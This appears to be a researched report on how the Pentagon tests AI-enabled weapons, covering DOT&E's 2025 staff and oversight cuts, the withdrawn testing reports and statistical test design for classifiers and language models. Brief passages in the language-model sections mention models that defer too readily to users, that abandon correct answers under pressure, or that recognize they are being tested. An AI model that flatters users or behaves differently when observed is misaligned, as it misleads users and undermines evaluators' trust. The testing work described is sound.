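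### The office that has to judge these plans

Someone at DOT&E has to ask that question, and the office has far fewer people than when the manual came out. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the order by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

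The order cut authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, but fewer than 96 people left because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 were filled, while a defense official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the office had 82 civilians. By January 2026 the number of posts had partly recovered to 45, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber program, cut from ten posts to five, was back up to nine, but land warfare, cut from 19 to four, had regained only one of the 15 it lost.

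Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganization eliminated a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. This may be the most relevant loss for AI. The order kept the legal duty to approve test plans for major programs. Working out how to test a new kind of AI is easier to call non-essential, but the manual's promised update depends on that work.

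The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, a field Alexander had picked for a pilot. The order also ended contractor support, which for about two months disrupted the officers' access to test data that IDA manages for the Pentagon. An official in that position can still check that a plan contains a power calculation, but judging whether the planners of an AI test chose the right factors takes time and knowledge of the system.

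DOT&E's veto also applies to fewer programs. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, by GAO's count. POGO reports a drop from 251 to 152, perhaps because it used lists from different dates. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing or had been canceled or merged, and others because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. None of the published counts shows how many of the removed programs used AI.

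A program that leaves the list must still follow the AI manual, but DOT&E no longer approves its test plan, and enforcement falls to the service buying the system or to the Pentagon's acquisition chief. Most programs on the "middle tier" route, a faster path for prototypes and quick fielding, are already outside DOT&E's review. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the list, and action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. A manager who wants to field an AI tool quickly would have reason to consider that route.

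Hegseth has been open about the trade, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because troops who wait years for a better weapon are in danger too. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But in an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO warned of a risk, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the old office would have caught.

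### The withdrawn reports

Outsiders have also lost the easiest way to check on the tests. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which described how the tests of major weapons had gone and whether they were adequate. It moved the reports to a site that requires a military access card.

The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft, for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, that it withdrew the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. The concern is reasonable in principle, since language models are good at this kind of compiling. But it is a weak reason for withdrawing old reports, which any serious adversary could have copied years ago. POGO also found that the files were still on the public website on August 17 for anyone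 who had the addresses.

Warren and Norcross argued that the removal also defied the law, which requires DOT&E to give Congress a version of each annual report that is unclassified and needs no special handling. Critics quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) saw the removal and the staff cuts as parts of one effort to reduce scrutiny. POGO has put copies of the reports online. The defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not make clear whether future reports will be public.

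## Designing a test for a classifier or a language model

A planner testing a learned model follows the same steps as one testing a bomb, but each run may cost almost nothing, since a computer can label thousands of images in an hour. Most of the effort goes into working out which conditions matter and getting test data the developer hasn't already used.

### The task and the response

A hypothetical drone's mission is to find enemy vehicles in time for a unit to act. A good response for its operational test is the time from arrival over the search area to a correct report, which depends on the crew and the radio link as well as the model. But there will be too few live flights to explore the model's weaknesses, so testers also need a response for the model alone, which they can measure on recorded images.

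Accuracy, the share of right answers, is often a bad measure. If one image in a hundred contains a vehicle, a model that never reports one is 99 percent accurate. Precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the model reports) are more informative, and developers can usually raise one by letting the other fall. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose contractor has an incentive only to catch attacks. Training would then increase false alarms, possibly until the detector was unusable. Testers should find out what the developer trained the model to maximize, and whether troops want the same thing.

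Right-or-wrong scoring also throws away information, just as recording only "hit or miss" does for a bomb. Mistaking a tank for an armored carrier is less serious than mistaking it for an ambulance. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes scores, developed by Virginia Tech researchers working for DOT&E, that give partial credit for less serious mistakes. The researchers tried five versions on made-up outputs and found that the ranking of cautious and bold models depended heavily on the weights used in the scores. Operators should therefore set the weights before the test.

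### Choosing the factors

Operators can name some conditions that probably matter to the drone, such as haze and camouflage. To look for others, the Virginia Tech team ran a designed experiment on RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft. The factors were image resolution, type of landscape, hour of day, season and viewing angle. The team trained 31 small detection models, leaving one level of one factor out of each model's training data, and tested them on images with and without the missing level. As a control, they also included a randomly generated factor, which should have had no effect.

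The control had no significant effect, as expected. Leaving a resolution, landscape or hour out of the training data significantly changed precision, recall and a score that combines them, while leaving out a season significantly changed only recall. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center report does not give the size of these effects. The experiment tested what a model needs to see in training, which is not quite the same as testing where a finished model does badly. If researchers leave out combinations of levels instead of single ones, the number of models soon becomes unmanageable. Still, a program with access to the training data could run a similar experiment in developmental testing and give the operational testers a shorter list of factors.

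### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense's AI manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Developers fit the model to the training dataset, which nobody may use to evaluate operational performance. They use the validation dataset, drawn from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share the test dataset, which may also come from that population, so that they evaluate the finished model consistently.

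The independent test dataset matters most for operational testing. It shares no instances with the other three datasets, and the developers never see it. It must represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and mix familiar conditions with new ones. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers build the test datasets and withhold them.

A careless planner could follow these rules and still learn little. Two video frames taken a second apart are different instances, but they show nearly the same scene. If the frames of one flight are split at random between the training and independent sets, almost everything in the independent set will closely resemble the training data. It is safer to assign each flight entirely to one set, and better still to draw the two sets from different places and dates.

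### An invented test with 144 combinations

Suppose the planner chooses five factors for the drone's classifier. There are four terrains, three ranges, three light conditions, two states of the air, and vehicles with or without camouflage nets. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 144 combinations.

A combinatorial design needs far fewer cases if it only has to include every pair of levels at least once. There are 77 such pairs here. Twelve of them combine a terrain with a range, and each case can contain only one of them, so the design needs at least 12 cases. The following set reaches that minimum.

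| Case | Terrain | Range | Light | Air | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Near | Day | Clear | Bare |
| 2 | Desert | Medium | Dusk | Clear | Netted |
| 3 | Desert | Far | Night | Haze | Bare |
| 4 | Forest | Near | Dusk | Haze | Bare |
| 5 | Forest | Medium | Night | Haze | Netted |
| 6 | Forest | Far | Day | Clear | Netted |
| 7 | Town | Near | Night | Clear | Netted |
| 8 | Town | Medium | Day | Haze | Bare |
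| 9 | Town | Far | Dusk | Haze | Netted |
| 10 | Snow | Near | Day | Haze | Netted |
| 11 | Snow | Medium | Dusk | Clear | Bare |
| 12 | Snow | Far | Night | Clear | Bare |

The set includes snow at night, snow in haze, and haze at night, but never all three together. Covering every combination of three levels would take at least 36 cases.

### Are the test data adequate?

In its AI manual, the Department of Defense suggests two measures of adequacy but sets no passing score for either. One is how far the test data differ from the training data. The other is whether the test data contain the combinations of features that the system will meet in operation.

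Researchers have developed measures for both ideas. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a dataset. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a variant called set difference coverage, which compares two datasets. If the drone's test images contain all 77 pairs and the training images lack seven of them, about 9 percent of the pairs in the test images are new to the model.

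According to the Department of Defense guidebook, test data too similar to the training data don't show how a model performs in unfamiliar conditions, while data that are too different may make the model fail without evaluators learning much. A planner can include both kinds and report the results separately. The Virginia Tech team found that performance varied more on test images with combinations missing from the training data, which is a good reason not to average the two sets of results.

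The comparison with operations is harder because someone has to specify what troops will encounter. According to the guidebook, measures for this are generally lacking, and planners will probably have to rely on expert judgment until later testing produces results. Coverage also includes only labeled factors, and a combination counts as covered equally whether it appears in one image or a thousand. For continuous factors such as range, the score depends on where the planner draws the line between "medium" and "far".

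### Finding failures and estimating performance

In its July 2013 memo on best practices, DOT&E judged combinatorial designs inappropriate "in most cases" for characterization, because they have low power to detect differences across the operational envelope. The 12 cases, for example, are too few to estimate the overall average, the main effects and all the two-factor interactions, which total 41 quantities. The average and main effects are only ten quantities, but an analyst who estimates just those has to assume that there are no interactions.

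Gilmore did see a use for these designs in software testing, where the same input always gives the same output. One run is enough to show whether a combination causes a fault, so statistical power is irrelevant. The memo described these designs as suited mainly to developmental testing, and to operational testing only for business systems.

Eleven years later, the Department of Defense gave combinatorial testing a bigger role by listing it among the methods in its AI manual. But 12 cases are still too few to estimate performance, so the 2013 objection applies to any plan that uses them that way.

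A classifier doesn't fit neatly into either of the memo's categories. A frozen model will usually give the same answer to the same image, but it can give different answers to two images of a bare vehicle in hazy desert at night. Even a search for failures therefore needs more than one image of each set of conditions. If the model misses 20 percent of vehicles in these conditions, a single image has only a one in five chance of revealing the problem, and it takes 14 independent images to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

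The pass rate over a combinatorial set is also a poor estimate of the pass rate in the field. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) showed this with categories such as person, vehicle and accessory. The selected test data spread roughly evenly over the categories, and resembled the training data less as the requirement rose from pairs to combinations of three and four. In the drone example, half of the 12 cases are in haze. If the classifier finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear air and 60 percent in haze, its average over the set is 77.5 percent. If a tenth of missions are flown in haze, the field average is 91.5 percent. An analyst can reweight the results to match field conditions if there are enough images of each condition.

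The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests that design of experiments may work for measuring average performance, but that finding worst-case performance needs red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next input and look for failures between the planned points. It cautions that designed experiments tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are, and that test points may have to be denser and spread more widely than usual. The automated search tools it describes all need an accredited simulation. The analyst should leave any failures found by the search out of the average, because the testers were looking for them.

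### Ten thousand images from 20 flights

A program manager may object that all this is unnecessary because the program already has 10,000 test images. Suppose they come from 20 flights, with 500 images each. Images from one flight share the same weather, sun and roads, so if the classifier gets one wrong it is more likely to get the others wrong. Statisticians measure this with a correlation. If it is only 0.1 within a flight, the number of independent images that would carry the same information is:

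10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 196

With a measured accuracy of 90 percent, the margin of error is then about 4 percentage points either way, whereas a calculation that treated the images as independent would give 0.6. Taking more images on the same 20 flights hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 200 independent images. Spreading the same 10,000 images over 40 flights would nearly double the information, to the equivalent of about 386 independent images.

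The choice of flights also matters. If ten were in haze and ten in clear air, the test would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent, and if all 20 were in clear air, it could not detect the fall.

Flights are expensive, so there is a case for combining a few realistic tests with many cheap ones. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), of Purdue, Virginia Tech and DOT&E, make this case in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*. They use "fidelity" to mean how closely a test represents the real system and its surroundings. They illustrate the approach with a target-spotting drone but don't report a designed experiment.

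The Acquisition Innovation Research Center report gives results from simulated driving scenes used to test a car's vision system. An algorithm chose each test by weighing the computing it required against how much it would reduce uncertainty about whether the system met its requirements. It reached the target after 17 tests, using 1.61 units of computing. Using only the most realistic scenes took 10 tests and 4.34 units, and choosing at random took 12 tests and 3.07 units. The algorithm therefore used 63 percent less computing than relying on the most realistic scenes. This was one example and every test was simulated, so it doesn't establish that scenes requiring little computing predict performance on a real road.

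### Factors for a language model

The AI manual excludes generative AI, so planners need another source for testing language models. The most practical is *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a survey by a former Army evaluator. It assumes a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents, such as an assistant that helps mechanics find instructions in repair manuals.

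O'Brien suggests factors for each part of such a system. Users differ in experience and available time. Their prompts may contain typing errors, jargon, false assumptions or several instructions at once. Documents may be badly scanned or out of date, contradict one another, or put essential information in a table or diagram. The software around the model also adds variation. The survey also lists success and consistency as factors, though in a designed experiment they are responses.

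Nobody could test every combination of these factors, so the planner has to choose. *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of medical questions put to AI, suggests preferring factors that testers can vary without presupposing another factor. A user's confidence in a false belief, for example, does not qualify because it exists only in prompts that contain a false belief.

Paired prompts make comparisons more precise. Testers ask the same question with and without a typing error, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. O'Brien also recommends reversing questions, such as asking which part fits a pump and then which pump takes that part. Earlier research found that models trained on a fact in one direction could fail to recall it in the other. Newer models may do better, and testers could use these pairs to check.

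Some test questions should have no answer in the documents, so that the right response is "I don't know". A system that always answers could score 100 percent on answerable questions and still invent a torque setting that the manual doesn't give. O'Brien adds questions whose answer is "no" and prompts that contain a mistake, because training on human feedback can make models agree with users too readily.

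Testers should also repeat identical prompts. Differences in wording are harmless if every answer is acceptable, but a system that switches between right and wrong answers is a problem. Asking "Are you sure?" can reveal whether it abandons a correct answer under mild pressure. Repeating prompts is no substitute for asking more questions. Fifty questions asked ten times each give 500 answers, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 91 independent answers. Testers have to clear the conversation between trials, or earlier prompts may influence later answers. If a model can recognize that it is being tested, its results are weaker evidence of how it will perform in the field.

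### Benchmarks and scoring

Developers usually report benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of questions. These scores are useful for comparing models, and O'Brien likens them to developmental testing. But a single score averages over the conditions that a designed test would separate, and it may be too high if the model's training data included the questions. It also doesn't measure whether a mechanic finishes the repair. O'Brien prefers questions that the evaluators write themselves, which avoids leaked questions but takes more work and makes systems from different programs harder to compare.

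Testers then have to grade the answers. Another language model can do this quickly, but its mistakes distort the results. Suppose the model accepts 90 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones. If the tested system's true success rate is 90 percent with clean scans and 70 percent with poor ones, the measured rates will be 83 and 69 percent. The measured effect of scan quality shrinks from 20 points to 14, which makes it harder to detect. For summaries and other tasks that need judgment, O'Brien recommends a panel of human experts. A sensible compromise is to have the panel grade a sample and use those grades to estimate the grading model's error rates.

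### Experiments on prompts

The survey contains no results from a military system, but researchers have run designed experiments on language models. When there are few factors, they can test every combination. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of one factor in the system's instructions and four in the user's style, such as a commanding or insulting tone, and measured factual accuracy and deference. A full factorial design like this can show whether an insult has a larger effect when the user is also giving orders.

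With more factors, testers have to run only a fraction of the possible combinations. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 instructions that people add to prompts, with exactly three in each prompt. The experiment used 21 of the 455 possible prompts, each on the same 200 mathematics problems, which required 4,200 answers from a small open model instead of 91,000. Each instruction appeared in only about four prompts on average, so a design like this is better for choosing what to study next than for determining how instructions interact.

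A test's response variable can include a trade-off. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varied four features of prompts for a DeepSeek model and scored each answer by the quality of its proof minus a penalty for length. The main questions were where to put the statement of the model's role and whether to include formulas. The experiment also varied the prompt's wordiness and the detail of the role statement so that their effects would not be confounded with those of the main factors.

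Studies differ most in whether they repeat each condition. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence and crossed the type of evidence with the subject, question, format, stakes and model, sampling every combination repeatedly. To vary the stakes, one pair of prompts had the user ask for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's protocol. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) compared two kinds of prompt, two ways of giving examples and two models, but collected only one response per condition, so it could not measure how much the answers would vary between repeated runs.

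None of these experiments had troops carrying out a mission, so they are closer to a laboratory test of a radar than to an operational test. But they show that factorial and fractional designs are practical for language models, where testers can control the prompt exactly and repeat it easily.

### Testing again after an update

Under the AI manual, test plans must explain how changes in a system's performance relate to earlier testing. Testers may also expand the independent test dataset over time, and the requirements and test plans should define how it will grow. The Department of Defense wants testers to consider what happens when developers compress a model to fit different hardware. For the drone, that means testing the compressed version that will fly.

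Comparing overall scores before and after an update can hide a serious loss. Suppose the old classifier gets 900 of 1,000 independent images right and the new one gets 910. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 50. If most of the 50 are night images, a unit that fights at night is worse off. Running both versions on the same images and comparing the results by condition would reveal this.

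If testers use the same images after every update, developers who keep getting feedback on them may end up tuning the model to them. A planner can keep part of the set fixed for comparisons and add new images each round. For language models, O'Brien also recommends repeating the experiment as the system changes, which spreads the high initial cost of designing it over many tests.

Performance can also decline even if the model doesn't change, for example because an enemy adopts new camouflage. Testers call this drift, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing recent inputs with the data used to develop the model. The drone has to record its model's inputs and outputs for this comparison, so testers need to ask for the recording equipment while engineers are still designing the system. The program also has to keep paying for test teams and tools that it might otherwise cut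 after fielding.
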